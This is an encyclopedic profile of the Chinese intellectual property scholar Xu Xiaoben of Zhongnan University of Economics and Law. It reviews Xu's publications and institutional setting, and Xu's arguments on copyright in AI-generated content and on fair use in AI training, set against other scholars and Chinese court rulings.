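# Xu Xiaoben: legal scholar of intellectual property and AI at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

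## Who is Xu Xiaoben, and what is known of the career?

Xu Xiaoben (徐小奔) is a Chinese legal scholar at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law (中南财经政法大学, ZUEL) in Wuhan. Xu works on intellectual property law and on civil law, which covers property, contracts and compensation between private parties. Since 2019 Xu has also written about copyright and artificial intelligence.

Xu has published on whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted text, images and music without permission, and on whether anybody owns what the models produce. Xu was also one of seven experts who tried to answer these questions in an unofficial proposal for a Chinese AI law, known as the scholars' draft. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the proposal dates from 16 March 2024 and had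 not become law when the database's editors collected the text that October.

Two legal terms matter for nearly everything Xu has written about AI. Originality (独创性) is the quality a creation must have for copyright to protect it as a work. On the usual account, the author must have made it independently and with at least a little creativity. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2025), in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法*, call originality the core standard for telling works from non-works, so the dispute over AI output is largely about originality. Fair use (合理使用, also translated "reasonable use") is use of a protected work that the law allows without permission or payment. The dispute over training is about whether it counts as fair use. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), both Xu's colleagues at ZUEL, explain in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究* that a developer who wants to avoid infringing copyright must either obtain a licence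 beforehand or rely on a legal exemption. They doubt that ordinary licensing can cover the volume of material that training needs.

### Rank and posts

The earliest firm date in Xu's career is November 2016, when *知识产权南湖快讯* (2016), a newsletter of the ZUEL Intellectual Property Research Center (hereafter the IPR Research Center), summarised a new article by Xu and listed the author as a lecturer at the center. Xu was an associate professor by 2022, according to *Supervisors of Intellectual Property Law (2022)* (2023), a directory of master's supervisors that ZUEL posted online in June 2023. Xu appears with the same rank in March 2024 in the list of drafters in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the scholars' draft. Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, law professors in Beijing and Xi'an, head that list. No official profile giving Xu's degrees, year of appointment,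 other offices or any promotion in 2025 or 2026 has come to light.

Xu was last reported as an associate professor (副教授), a rank above lecturer and below full professor in Chinese universities. The CV that Tongji University (2026) publishes for Zhu Xuezhong, another intellectual property scholar, gives an example of progress through these ranks. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also in Wuhan, Zhu became an assistant in 1987, a lecturer in 1991, an associate professor in 1994 and a professor in 1998, and gained permission to supervise doctoral students in 2001. These dates don't indicate how quickly someone who started decades later would be promoted.

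A master's supervisor (硕士生导师) guides postgraduate students through their research and thesis. Academics of several ranks can hold this role, so it is weak evidence of seniority. ZUEL's directory includes seven lecturers, three associate professors and ten full professors, among them Wu Handong, a former president of the university.

The directory gives Xu's research fields as intellectual property law and civil law, and several colleagues list the same or similar subjects. The entry does not mention AI, digital copyright or new technology, although Xu had already published on AI and copyright by 2022 and a few other supervisors name such specialities. A directory entry is weak evidence of what a scholar works on, but this one suggests that ZUEL presented Xu as a general intellectual property lawyer with a grounding in civil law. The early publications fit that description.

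Xu's two 2024 articles on AI list the IPR Research Center as the first affiliation and ZUEL's law school as another, and one also lists the university's institute for digital law. Both carry the same grant number, from a 2022 programme of China's Ministry of Education that funds major projects at designated research centers. The shared grant shows that the articles belong to one funded line of work, but it does not show that Xu leads the project.

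### Publications from 2016 to 2024

There is firm evidence for five articles. Xu has very probably written more, so the gaps between the dates should not count for much.

| Date | Journal | Subject | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, no. 5 | 法商研究 (*Studies in Law and Business*) | Reasonable royalties as damages for patent infringement | None |
| 2019, no. 3 | 交大法学 (*SJTU Law Review*) | Fair use of copyrighted works in deep learning | Yang Yinan |
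| 2024, no. 1 | 中国法学 (*China Legal Science*) | Equal copyright protection for AI-generated content | None |
| 2024, no. 4 | 法学评论 (*Law Review*) | Training of AI models as fair use | None |
| 2024, no. 4 | 中国版权 (*China Copyright*) | Private interests of authors in ancient China | Bao Liping |

The 2016 article, which is not about AI, starts from the problem that Chinese courts were awarding patent owners little money for infringement. Under Article 65 of the Patent Law, as then numbered, a court could calculate damages from the owner's actual loss, the infringer's profit, or a reasonable royalty, based on what a licence to use the patent would have cost. Most commentators regarded the royalty as the easiest to prove. Yet according to the summary from the IPR Research Center, courts used any of these rules in fewer than 3% of infringement cases, and very rarely relied on the royalty alone.

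Xu traces part of the problem to the meaning of "damage". Civil lawyers traditionally measure loss by the difference theory (差额说), which compares the victim's present position with the position the victim would be in had the wrong never happened. This works well enough for a dented car, but Xu finds two difficulties in applying it to patent royalties. The first is whether an owner must be using the patent to claim, since an owner who has never made or sold the invention has lost no sales and may therefore have no loss under the theory. The second is that the law allowed courts to award a multiple of the licence fee. If a licence would have cost 1 million yuan and the court awards 2 million, the extra million has no obvious justification under the principle of full compensation, which requires damages to cover the loss and no more.

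Xu would replace the before-and-after comparison with a normative concept of damage (规范损害), under which the law determines what counts as a loss. A patent gives its owner a chance to profit from a market, so an infringer who destroys or shrinks that chance has done damage, even if the owner had no factory. The court has to put a value on the lost chance because the accounts don't show one. Xu would apply the same concept to awards of the infringer's profits.

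On this view, the reasonable royalty becomes a minimum that requires the least evidence from the owner and secures the most basic level of compensation. To set the amount, the court imagines the contract the two sides would have made, and it must decide whose standpoint to take and what date to use. To determine what is "reasonable", Xu turns to the Georgia-Pacific factors, a checklist that American courts took from a 1970 patent case.

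This might not have raised awards by much. A better concept of damage helps an owner who cannot show lost sales, but it does not produce evidence of what a licence was worth, and a judge valuing a lost chance has more room for error than one adding up invoices. Xu seems aware of the problem. The article ends with a call for closer interpretation of the three calculation rules and for courts to encourage both sides to bring evidence, so that judges can weigh all of it, with some open value judgment, when they set the sum.

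Three years later, in 2019, Xu and Yang Yinan published an article on fair use in deep learning, the technique in which a layered network of simple computing units adjusts itself to large numbers of examples. Xu was therefore writing about copyright in AI training well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and chatbots made the issue familiar to the public. Xu (2024), a sole-authored article titled *技术中立视角下人工智能模型训练的著作权合理使用*, returns to the issue and defends training as fair use on the ground of technology neutrality. The other AI article of that year, Xu (2024), *论人工智能生成内容的著作权法平等保护*, concerns AI-generated content.

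Xu's subject had changed more than the method. In 2016 Xu took a provision that courts hardly used and reinterpreted one concept in it to make it workable. In the article on AI output, Xu similarly proposes treating the AI as a legal subject in form only, then giving the copyright to its human user under existing rules on joint and commissioned works. In both cases Xu looks first for a solution in existing law. This is a civil lawyer's habit, and it may explain why a specialist in patent damages could move to AI without starting afresh.

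Of the three articles from 2024, that one also appeared in the most prominent journal. The China Law Society's 中国法学 had an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations a recent article receives in a year) of 6.241, against 2.308 for Wuhan University's 法学评论 and 0.498 for 中国版权, the journal of the Copyright Society of China. These figures don't measure the quality of any one article, but they give some idea of which of Xu's arguments other Chinese lawyers were most likely to come across.

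Xu also continued to write about general copyright law. In the same year, Xu and Bao Liping (2024), in *论中国古代作者"私益"保护*, examined what Chinese authors gained from their writing before copyright existed. They begin by observing that trade bodies for publishers appeared in China only in the last years of the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. But authors, printers, printing technology and a market for books, which one would expect to find where copyright is about to emerge, had all been widespread since the Song dynasty (960–1279).

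Xu and Bao explain how authors fared in this setting through the imperial examinations, which the state used to choose its officials and for which candidates studied the Confucian classics. Writers were largely the same people who sat the examinations. Confucian thought gave them motives for writing beyond self-interest and a view of profit that included more than direct payment. Works therefore circulated by other routes besides the commercial print trade, which printer-publishers ran. Authors could benefit directly from book sales and indirectly from the careers their writing helped to open and recognition from other scholars. Xu and Bao argue that these indirect rewards in effect did much to protect authors' private interests (私益).

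This is plausible as an account of reward but less so as an account of protection. An official post or the esteem of other scholars could reward a writer, but neither gave the writer the power to stop a printer from reproducing the text, and copyright consists largely of that power. A writer seeking a reputation might even have welcomed the copies. The history looks more useful where Xu and Bao apply it to the present, in interpreting moral rights (著作人身权), which are authors' personal, non-economic rights, such as the right to have one's name on the work. A scholar whose advancement depended on reputation would have cared a good deal about whose name a text carried, even without expecting payment for each copy.

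## How is research on AI law organised at Xu's university?

Several bodies at ZUEL research AI law, and most of them deal with much more than AI. Xu's 2024 articles on AI name three of them: the IPR Research Center, the Law School and the Digital Rule of Law Institute (数字法治研究院). ZUEL also has an Intellectual Property School (知识产权学院), which shares history and some staff with the center.

### The center, the schools and the institute

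The center began in 1988 as a teaching and research center for intellectual property at the Zhongnan Institute of Political Science and Law, one of ZUEL's predecessors. In 2004 the Ministry of Education made it a key research base for the humanities and social sciences (教育部人文社会科学重点研究基地). According to ZUEL's prospectus for 2026 master's applicants, it is the only key base in China that specialises in intellectual property. In 2006 the university gained the right to award master's degrees and doctorates in intellectual property.

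ZUEL presents this history as that of the Intellectual Property School, so its documents barely distinguish the school from the center. The prospectus gives no separate founding date for the school, which teaches students from bachelor's to doctoral level and has 22 full-time teachers and 199 postgraduates. Some people belong to both. ZUEL's 2022 directory of supervisors lists Zhan Ying as deputy director of the center and vice dean of the school (there called the Intellectual Property Institute). The school's website also has a profile of Ming Chenxu, who became a lecturer at the center in 2024 after publishing on patents in medical AI.

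The Law School is far larger, and had more than 210 full-time teachers according to ZUEL's 2025 prospectus, *2025年招收攻读硕士学位研究生学院（中心）简介*. It also publishes 法商研究, which carried Xu's 2016 article on patent damages. In the 2026 prospectus, both the Law School and the Intellectual Property School claim the National Copyright Administration's international copyright research base, so a school-by-school count of ZUEL's official titles would include some of them twice.

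These titles reflect working ties with the state. The Intellectual Property School has long-term agreements with the Ministry of Commerce, the national intellectual property and copyright offices, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the Supreme People's Court. Several of the research bases created under them study how to carry out or enforce intellectual property policy. This gives ZUEL's scholars a way to reach the officials who write and apply the rules, but it isn't evidence that Xu has done so.

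The Digital Rule of Law Institute is the least documented. ZUEL's 2025 prospectus placed it in the School of National Governance, which the university had founded in May 2022 for new and cross-disciplinary branches of law. Digital law (数字法学) was then one of that school's five subjects. In April 2025 ZUEL reorganised the school around discipline inspection, the system for investigating misconduct by officials. By the 2026 prospectus, digital law had moved to the Law School, and the governance school's list of research bodies no longer included the institute. That list is not exhaustive, so the institute may have moved, closed or been left out. No source was found for its founding date or the name of its head.

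ZUEL's public pages list the following office-holders. The dates show when each person held the post, not when they were appointed, and some may have been replaced since.

| Body | Office-holders |
|---|---|
| IPR Research Center | Cao Xinming, director (December 2020); Peng Xuelong, director, and Zhan Ying, deputy director (2022); Wu Handong, honorary director (May 2024) |
| Intellectual Property School | Huang Yuye, dean, and Zhan Ying, vice dean (2022) |
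| Law School | Jiang He and Xiao Zhiyuan, vice deans (2022); Li Jun, vice dean (May 2024) |
| Digital Rule of Law Institute | None found |

### The grant behind Xu's articles on AI

The two articles share a grant, project 22JJD820030, which is one of the Ministry of Education's major projects at its key research bases. Base status is separate from project funding. A center first becomes a base, and the ministry then approves individual projects, each with its own number.

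Judging by its number, Xu's grant is very probably a law project from the 2022 round. In China's standard classification of disciplines, 820 is the code for law and 740 the code for linguistics. Huaqiao University's *Research Projects* (2023), a staff member's web page, lists a project from the same series, 22JJD740018, with an approval date of 20 February 2023. If the ministry approved the whole round together, Xu's project was about a year old when the first of Xu's two articles appeared in early 2024.

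No public record found so far gives the project's title, leader or budget. The project number doesn't show that the project is about AI, since a project on general copyright reform could also have supported two articles on AI.

Another scheme is more clearly connected with new technology. In 2018 the education and science ministries approved a base at ZUEL for studying intellectual property and the "technological revolution of the new era". Its chief experts were Wu Handong on the Chinese side and Joseph Straus, a patent scholar, on the foreign side. Straus was joined by some 20 specialists from institutions that included Oxford, the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck institute for innovation and competition in Munich. ZUEL's account of the base does not mention Xu.

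### The seminar of December 2020

The best evidence that Xu took part in the center's AI work is a seminar on AI and intellectual property in the age of big data. The center held it on 13 December 2020, partly online because of the pandemic, for the universities' committee of a national intellectual property society. A long report in the center's newsletter for that month lists Xu as an associate professor at the center, at least a year before the 2022 directory lists the same rank.

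Seven people spoke before the panel Xu sat on. Some discussed patents or the use of AI in patent services, but two addressed the questions that Xu would take up in 2024. Liu Youhua of Xiangtan University divided machine learning into input, learning and output, and found a risk of copyright infringement at each stage. For instance, a developer might scrape a website against its rules or digitise printed works without permission, and the finished system might produce something substantially similar to a work it had learned from.

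Liu thought some machine learning should count as fair use, but not all of it. Large internet companies controlled most of the technology, and letting them use other people's works for free would make authors subsidise their progress. Liu saw more promise in a statutory licence (法定许可), under which a developer needs no permission but must pay, but expected it to be hard to run and left open whether it was the ideal solution.

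Mei Shuwen of Nanjing University of Science and Technology asked whether the law could treat an AI as an author. Chinese courts had recently reached different conclusions. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court found some originality in a computer-assisted report but held that a written work needs a human creator, while another court protected an article produced with Dreamwriter, Tencent's writing software. Mei argued that if a system really made its own choices, and the originality came from them, the law could deem it the author. The developer and the user would settle ownership separately by contract, and without a contract the rights would go to the user. Mei also acknowledged that the problem might be a false one, because lawyers are poorly placed to judge how far the technology has come.

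Xu spoke on the closing panel with Wu Handong and Liu Xin, a researcher at the center. Xu thought the sharpest conflict between AI and intellectual property law was over the legal subject, meaning who or what can hold rights. People were contributing much less to creating works than before, Xu said, but there were two obstacles to granting an AI legal personality: whether it can form and express an intention, as a party to a contract must, and who is responsible when it infringes someone's rights.

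Xu then argued that copyright had come to focus more on rewarding investors, and that authors were becoming more and more detached from their works. Xu therefore thought that a decision on whether copyright law should grant rights in this area should take account of the AI industry and encourage both developers and users to innovate. This economic argument does not remove Xu's two obstacles.

The newsletter covers Xu's remarks in only one paragraph, which is too little to infer a full theory from. The remarks show that Xu was working on the problem of the legal subject more than three years before proposing, in 2024, to treat the AI as a subject in form only. Like Mei's proposal, Xu's gives the AI a legal role and the user the rights. Xu could have heard the idea at the seminar, but there is no evidence that Xu took it from there.

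### Conferences, teaching and the newsletter since 2022

Later events on AI involved other parts of the university. ZUEL's *Global Law Perspective第4讲* (2022), a notice on the Law School's website, announced a lecture on AI innovation and the use of data, with the University of Augsburg and Jiangsu University as partners. On 26 May 2024, ZUEL and Durham University held a larger event, an international conference on AI and private law, which governs relations between individuals and companies. The Law School's civil and commercial lawyers organised it with the school of law and economics that ZUEL runs with Sapienza University of Rome.

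More than 20 scholars from China and Europe attended. According to ZUEL's research bulletin for June 2024, they discussed data and property, liability for harm, regulation, legal education and China's plans for AI legislation. Vice-president Xu Diyu, a civil lawyer, reminded them that the State Council had put a draft AI law on its annual legislative plan. The scholars' draft of an AI law was then ten weeks old. The bulletin doesn't mention that draft. It also doesn't mention Xu Xiaoben, who may still have attended, since it names only some of the participants.

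ZUEL's best-known event in the field, the IPR Nanhu Forum, covers intellectual property as a whole. ZUEL held it with Central South University in Changsha in April 2024. In a message published by Central South University's law school, the World Intellectual Property Organization described AI as both a tool for detecting infringement and a source of new worries about it. The 2025 forum, held in Wuhan on 12 and 13 April, drew over 700 participants to discuss "Chinese Modernization and IP System Innovation", according to ZUEL's *The 21st Session of Nanhu Forum* (2025).

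Teaching has changed more visibly. The Law School now offers a professional master's track in digital governance and compliance, besides doctorates and master's degrees in digital law. The joint school with Sapienza has a master's programme in the digital economy and the rule of law, and the school won approval in April 2025 to admit undergraduates in AI.

The clearest case of ZUEL staff helping to make an AI rule involves the School of Information Engineering, which is outside the law faculties. The school did technical assessment, research and consultation for China's measures on AI in weather services, which the national weather and internet regulators issued in April 2025. ZUEL calls them the country's first ministerial rules on using AI in a particular field.

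The center's newsletter has covered AI law more steadily than any of its events. The ninth issue came out in September 2013 and the 124th in February 2025, by which time the newsletter was monthly. Each issue combines official news with abstracts from Chinese and foreign journals, usually followed by recent work from the center's scholars. The February 2022 issue included an article on China's experience of protecting AI output. In May 2024 the newsletter summarized the EU's AI Act and its four levels of risk. The February 2025 issue covered a US Copyright Office report on AI output, Japan's AI bill and an article on the legal risks of training data.

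Zhan Ying edited at least the 2022 and 2024 issues. The newsletter is a digest of what the center thinks its readers should know about, so it doesn't amount to a research programme or a common position. Its main relevance to Xu's career is that it reported the 2016 article and the 2020 remarks.

### Wu Handong

Wu Handong (吴汉东) connects many of these bodies. Wu founded the Intellectual Property School, served as president of ZUEL and edited a widely used textbook on intellectual property law. In 2006 Wu was one of the lecturers at a study session on the subject for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body.

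At the 2020 seminar, Wu spoke of a "future jurisprudence" (未来法学) and offered three pairs of ideas for studying AI. Law can lag behind technology or anticipate it, protect technology or restrain it, and follow local or international needs. The newsletter's brief account lists these pairs with little supporting argument.

Wu took a more definite position in an article on whether copyright can protect AI-generated content, the abstract of which appeared in the center's May 2024 newsletter. Wu found that courts and officials in China and abroad had reached different results, but all had tried to keep the human author at the center of copyright. Wu thinks the theory behind this needs rebuilding because people and machines now create works together. In Wu's view, the law should distinguish the actual author, the author whom the law deems to exist (拟制作者) and the copyright owner. Wu would add to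 the existing rules on works, authors and ownership but keep the basic framework.

Xu's article on AI output also separates the AI's formal status from the ownership of the copyright and relies on existing rules. It appeared in the first issue of 中国法学 for 2024, before Wu's article came out in the third issue of another journal that year. Wu's article therefore cannot be its source, though Wu had been speaking about AI and intellectual property since at least 2020.

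Xu and Wu have few documented links. Both have worked at the center and supervised master's students in intellectual property law in 2022, and they sat on the same panel at a seminar in December 2020. Cao Xinming, who has also written on training data, spoke at that seminar as the center's director. No source found so far shows that Wu or Cao taught Xu, supervised Xu's research or contributed to Xu's articles on AI.

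## What does Xu argue about copyright in AI-generated content?

Xu argues that copyright should protect AI-generated content on the same terms as human work, and that the person who used the AI should own the copyright. The main statement of this view is the 2024 article in 中国法学. By "equal protection" (平等保护), Xu means that the law should judge the two kinds of output alike, not that people and machines should have equal standing.

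Xu therefore has to explain how AI output can qualify as a work, when lawyers usually look to a human author for originality, and who should own it.

### Why treat AI output like human work?

Xu starts from three premises. The first two are that AI output looks the same as human work and that it has the same kind of economic value, so a publisher could put either on a book cover. The third is that protecting AI output fits copyright's purpose of encouraging innovation.

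Xu expects equal copyright protection for human and AI-generated work to simplify licensing and court cases. If only human work had copyright, a buyer would have to find out how a picture was made before paying for a licence, and a court might have to separate its human parts from the rest. Equal protection would create a single market with one set of rules. Xu also expects more honest labelling, because designers who would lose copyright by admitting they used AI have a good reason to hide it. If the admission didn't affect their copyright, they could label their pictures truthfully, and AI output could develop its own market value.

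The friction argument is the best of these. Wan and Li (2026) report in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that Jiang Ge, another Chinese copyright scholar, makes a similar argument that people who can't tell which parts of a work are free to use will avoid all of it, so leaving the AI parts unprotected gives them little freedom. The labelling argument is weaker because equal protection removes a legal reason to hide the use of AI, but a designer whose customers pay less for AI pictures still has a commercial one. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so labelling no longer depends on encouragement from copyright law.

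The premise about innovation is the most open to dispute. Wan and Li, both at Renmin University of China, accept that copyright should encourage creation, but take this to mean that the law should not obstruct it. Users already have a strong reason to use AI, since it saves them from learning to draw or paying an illustrator. The United States does not protect pictures made from prompts alone, and Wan and Li cite the view that this has not seriously held back its AI industry. They add that favouring one industry puts others at a disadvantage, and that a government can support an industry directly if it needs help.

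They also fear that AI will use up forms of expression before human artists reach them. As an example of what machines can do, they mention the artist Jean Tinguely, whose painting machines made about 40,000 abstract pictures for an exhibition in 1959. But this harm comes from machines making pictures, whoever owns the copyright, so refusing copyright would reduce it only if people then generated fewer pictures.

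### The AI as a subject in form only

Xu separates two functions that the concept of a legal subject (法律主体) usually combines. A subject holds interests, so it can own things, receive money and sue. It is also a point of reference in legal reasoning, because many rules require someone in a particular position, such as an author to whom a court can attribute creative choices.

Copyright law already separates these functions to some extent, because the author of a work may not own it, as when an employee writes a manual that the employer owns. Xu builds on this by giving the AI only the reasoning function. The law would treat the AI as a subject in form, and humans would receive all the interests.

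Once the AI has a formal place in the process, the law can treat the exchange between person and machine as a single act of creation. The work's originality comes from the whole exchange, so a court need not find enough originality in the person's contribution alone. To settle who owns the work, Xu relies mainly on existing rules for joint creation, where several parties make a work together, and commissioned creation, where one party makes it at another's request. Xu would use these rules to give the copyright to the human user from the outset.

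The AI therefore never owns anything, so it can't sell a licence or sue a copier, and the user does not acquire the copyright from it by transfer. Its role is a little like that of the "reasonable person" in negligence cases, a legal construct that courts use in their reasoning but that cannot own property. Treating the AI as a subject in form also avoids the obstacles to legal personality that Xu raised at the December 2020 seminar, because such a subject does not need to form an intention and has no duties. A human or a company would still have to answer for output that infringes another person's copyright.

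The existing rules alone don't quite lead to this result. Under China's Copyright Law, joint authors share the copyright, and a person who took no part in creating a work cannot be a joint author. The parties to a commissioned work can decide by contract who owns the copyright. If they don't, it belongs to the party that made the work. Applied literally, with the AI as the maker, this rule would give the AI the copyright. To assign it to a human, Xu must add that a subject in form cannot hold interests. Even then, either the developer or the user could be the owner.

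### One illustration, step by step

Suppose a designer prompts an AI for a magazine illustration of a fox reading under a street lamp. The first picture is too dark, and the designer asks for warmer light and a smaller fox. After eight rounds, the designer keeps one version, and a website later copies it without permission.

Under Xu's approach, the picture is a candidate for protection because it looks like any other magazine illustration. The designer chose the subject, the light and the proportions, while the system determined the pattern of the fur, the shape of the street and many other details. A court would treat all eight rounds as one creative process, with the AI as a formal participant, and ask whether the result was original. It would not have to weigh the designer's choices against the system's.

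If so, the court would then decide who owns the copyright. Detailed revisions would suggest joint creation, while brief instructions that left nearly everything to the system would look more like a commission. Either way, the designer would own the copyright and could sue the website.

The designer might get the same result if the law simply treated the AI as a tool, as Li Yang and Xing Hetong (2024) do in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性*. They find the originality in the user's selection and arrangement of prompts. They also compare the output with a photograph, where a court need only judge the final image. They would allow the prompts as supporting evidence.

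The two theories give different results if the designer types "a fox" and accepts the first picture. This prompt involves hardly any selection or arrangement, so the tool theory offers little basis for protection. Xu can also count the machine's contribution, so his theory could protect far more output, including pictures whose owners made almost no effort.

### From the developer to the user

Xu had already published a version of this argument in 2021, in the article 论算法创作物的可版权性与著作权归属 ("On the copyrightability and ownership of algorithmic creations") in the journal 东方法学. The IPR Research Center's July 2021 newsletter names Xu as the sole author and summarises the article section by section.

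The 2021 article opposes what Xu calls the standard of subject–object consistency (主客体一致性标准), which ties the status of a creation to the status of its creator. On that standard, a poem can't be a work unless whatever produced it can be an author. Xu prefers a reader-centred view (读者中心主义), which evaluates the creation separately from its maker. In support, Xu notes that copyright already protects technical and practical works, and that works are bought and sold as commodities. Xu argues that the originality of machine output comes from "algorithmic freedom" (算法自由), which Xu regards as the technical form of an author's freedom of expression.

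Xu also answers the objection that only humans can think creatively. Xu argues that neither science nor evidence in court can establish whether something has free will, so reserving creativity for people is a legal choice about how to order human life, not a finding of fact. The law can therefore count what an algorithm does as creation if its values or functions provide a good enough reason. This would not show that the algorithm has free will, and Xu does not think that it makes the AI a person.

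The article calls the AI a "machine author" (机器作者), but only as a symbolic first link in the chain of licences, to reduce the cost of finding out who holds which rights. This resembles Xu's 2024 idea of a subject in form. In 2021, though, Xu treated the relationship between machine and human as commissioned creation, rejected joint creation, and gave the whole copyright to the AI's developers. By 2024 Xu accepted both kinds of creation and gave the copyright to users.

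The change probably reflects a different view of how people use AI. The earlier article emphasises the growing autonomy of machines, which makes the developer the most obvious human behind the output. The later one starts from the idea that people commonly create works by interacting with machines, which makes the user more prominent. But if the same device can support either owner, Xu needs a separate reason to prefer the user, such as that ownership would encourage people who make things with AI.

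### Does it matter how a work came about?

The similarity between AI output and human work supports Xu's position only if courts should judge a work by its appearance. Wan and Li reject this premise in their 2025 article, partly because copyright protects independent creation. Two people who write the same short poem without copying each other can each hold a copyright in it, and the identical texts don't explain why. Wan and Li argue that originality links a work to a particular person, and that a difference in the result is usually just a convenient sign of that link. They also deny that the postmodern idea that "the author is dead" makes the creative process irrelevant. This counts against the reader-centred view that Xu took in 2021.

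Their 2026 article applies the point directly to equal treatment. It does not discuss Xu by name, but its conclusion is almost the reverse of Xu's. Wan and Li think that different rules for AI output treat it equally, because the rules respond to a real difference in how it is made. In the same way, the law expects less care from a small child than from an adult without lowering its standards. They argue that the threshold for originality is low because a person can read only so much in a lifetime, while an AI may take in more than that in a month. A court should therefore compare a user's picture with what other users would have got from the same system, not with existing human pictures.

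Both sides accept that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree about what makes two pictures alike. Xu's best reply is again that AI-generated pictures are hard to tell from human-made ones, since a buyer sees only the picture. This practical argument weakens as labelling improves, and Wan and Li expect labels to make the difficulty manageable.

Their other objection is about causation, and it applies only to what they call purely prompted content, which the user does not alter afterwards. In the case of the fox, the designer chooses the prompt, the system determines the picture, and the designer decides whether to keep it. Wan and Li think the work is created in the second step. Keeping the picture no more makes the designer its author than accepting a manuscript makes a publisher one. Repeating the process does little to strengthen the designer's claim, because each new round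 starts from a picture the system has already made.

They accept that someone who directs a painter's every stroke can be the sole author if the painter adds nothing. But a prompt always leaves some choices to the AI, so they regard even a long one as only a more detailed request. The designer might gain copyright by repainting the fox by hand or in Photoshop. For pictures made only by prompting, they would rely for now on unfair competition law, which can stop some commercial copying without giving the user a full property right.

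Other scholars also emphasize human control. *论著作权对象认定的范式转换* (2024) argues that copyright should require a creative act, a will, a result and a causal link. In *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属*, Yu Wenwen (2022) argues that AI output should be left in the public domain because human will explains less of it as machines do more.

*论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准* (2024) argues that a strict demand for control would exclude much human work too. A watercolour painter, for example, cannot foresee every run of the paint. The article supports this point by distinguishing the intention to produce a certain kind of thing, such as a poem, from the intention behind its particular meaning. No author fully determines, foresees and controls the content of a work. The article also objects to applying to users China's rule that merely assisting a creator is not creation, because if the user is only an assistant, the AI must be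 the creator, which would make it a legal subject.

Xu's theory can answer that difficulty, because an AI that is a subject in form can occupy the creator's place without having any rights. But this answer concedes something to Wan and Li, who regard the prompt as assistance. A user who only assisted cannot be a joint author, so Xu would have to base the user's ownership on commissioning. Xu can then say that a client may own the copyright in a portrait someone else painted. In an ordinary commission, however, the painter has agreed to give up the copyright, usually for a fee. The AI has no copyright to give up and makes no agreement, so the case for the user's ownership again depends on markets and incentives.

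### What have Chinese courts decided?

Cao Bo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (2026) that Chinese courts have tended to grant copyright protection to AI-generated content, a trend Cao criticises. The landmark case is the Beijing Internet Court's November 2023 ruling on a picture called 春风送来了温柔 ("The spring breeze brings tenderness"). The user had entered prompts to get a first image, then revised it several times by changing the settings and adding prompts, including some for what to leave out. The court found that this showed the user's original contribution and protected the picture.

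A court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, followed the same approach for 伴心 ("Companion heart"), a picture that two companies had used in online promotion. Its maker had generated it from prompts, then reworked it in image-editing software. Wan and Li accept that editing by hand can be creative, so this case challenges their view less than the Beijing ruling does. In a case reported in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, refused copyright in AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant could not adequately document the creative process.

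These results partly agree with Xu's. When a picture qualifies, the copyright goes to the user, as Xu proposed in 2024 but not in 2021. But the courts reach this result by looking for the user's own contribution, without relying on a subject in form. A user who typed "a fox" and kept the first picture would probably lose in a Beijing court but might win under Xu's theory. The rulings therefore support Xu's choice of owner much more than the claim that person and machine should count as one creative whole.

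Cao Bo thinks even this much protection goes too far, because it distorts the incentive to create and reduces the material anyone may use. Cao would protect only compilations, where a person has selected and arranged AI output, and would let others use them under a statutory licence. The designer would then have no copyright in the picture of the fox. A book of such pictures could qualify, but others could reuse it without asking permission.

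## What does Xu argue about training AI on copyrighted works, and what does the scholars' draft law say?

Xu argues that developers may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as other rules protect the owners from unreasonable harm. The scholars' draft has a similar provision with different conditions, but neither his view nor the draft is law.

Training an AI model raises copyright questions because it begins with copying. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025) describe the usual sequence in *從技術本位到利益平衡*. A developer copies digital works into a dataset and runs them through a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, start at random values. Training adjusts the weights until they reflect patterns in the works. The developer or another company may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of works for a particular task. Both the dataset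 and the temporary copies made during this process may infringe the copyright owner's right to control reproduction.

### The 2019 article

Xu and Yang Yinan addressed the question in a 2019 article whose title translates as "On the fair use of copyright in AI deep learning" (论人工智能深度学习中著作权的合理使用). At the time, China's Copyright Law listed twelve situations in which people could use a work freely. The list didn't include machine learning or allow for new cases. An amendment in force since June 2021 added a thirteenth category for other situations that a law or administrative regulation provides for, so a separate AI law could now create an exception for training.

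The technology also changed. Zhang and Wang point out that until late 2022 most of the systems in dispute made predictions, recommendations or decisions. A face-recognition program doesn't compete with the photographs it was trained on, but a chatbot that writes stories may compete with novelists. Fair use was therefore harder to defend in 2024 than in 2019.

Some scholars still defend treating training as fair use. Liu Yunkai (2025), in *人工智能训练作品的著作权合理使用进路*, cites Xu and Yang and concludes that training carries a risk of infringement but harms neither the value of the works nor the owners' legitimate interests. Liu acknowledges a Ministry of Education grant whose number matches the one on Xu's 2024 articles except for a missing letter. This is probably a misprint, and if so, the same grant supported at least two scholars' work on training.

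### Technology neutrality

Xu's 2024 article on training starts from technology neutrality (技术中立), which lawyers usually take to mean that the law should judge what people do with a technology, not the technology itself. In 1984, for example, the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable merely for selling video recorders that some buyers might use to infringe copyright.

Xu says the principle of neutrality has guided fair use through successive conflicts over reproduction, communication, computer and internet technology, and that it includes an implicit preference for letting technology develop.

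That preference makes the principle less neutral than its name suggests. A rule that looked only at uses could go against developers if training turned out to harm authors. Li An (2023), a lecturer at Xu's research center, also reads the history differently, arguing in *机器学习的版权规则* that the disputes over temporary copies and player pianos show that fair use is only one of several options. After the player piano, the United States let manufacturers use published music without permission but made them pay a fixed fee. The technology still developed, and composers received money.

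### The three-step test, applied to 10,000 novels

Xu therefore needs a further reason to favour developers, and looks for it in the three-step test (三步检验法), which appears in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under the test, an exception to copyright must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. China's Copyright Law applies the last two conditions to every exception on its list.

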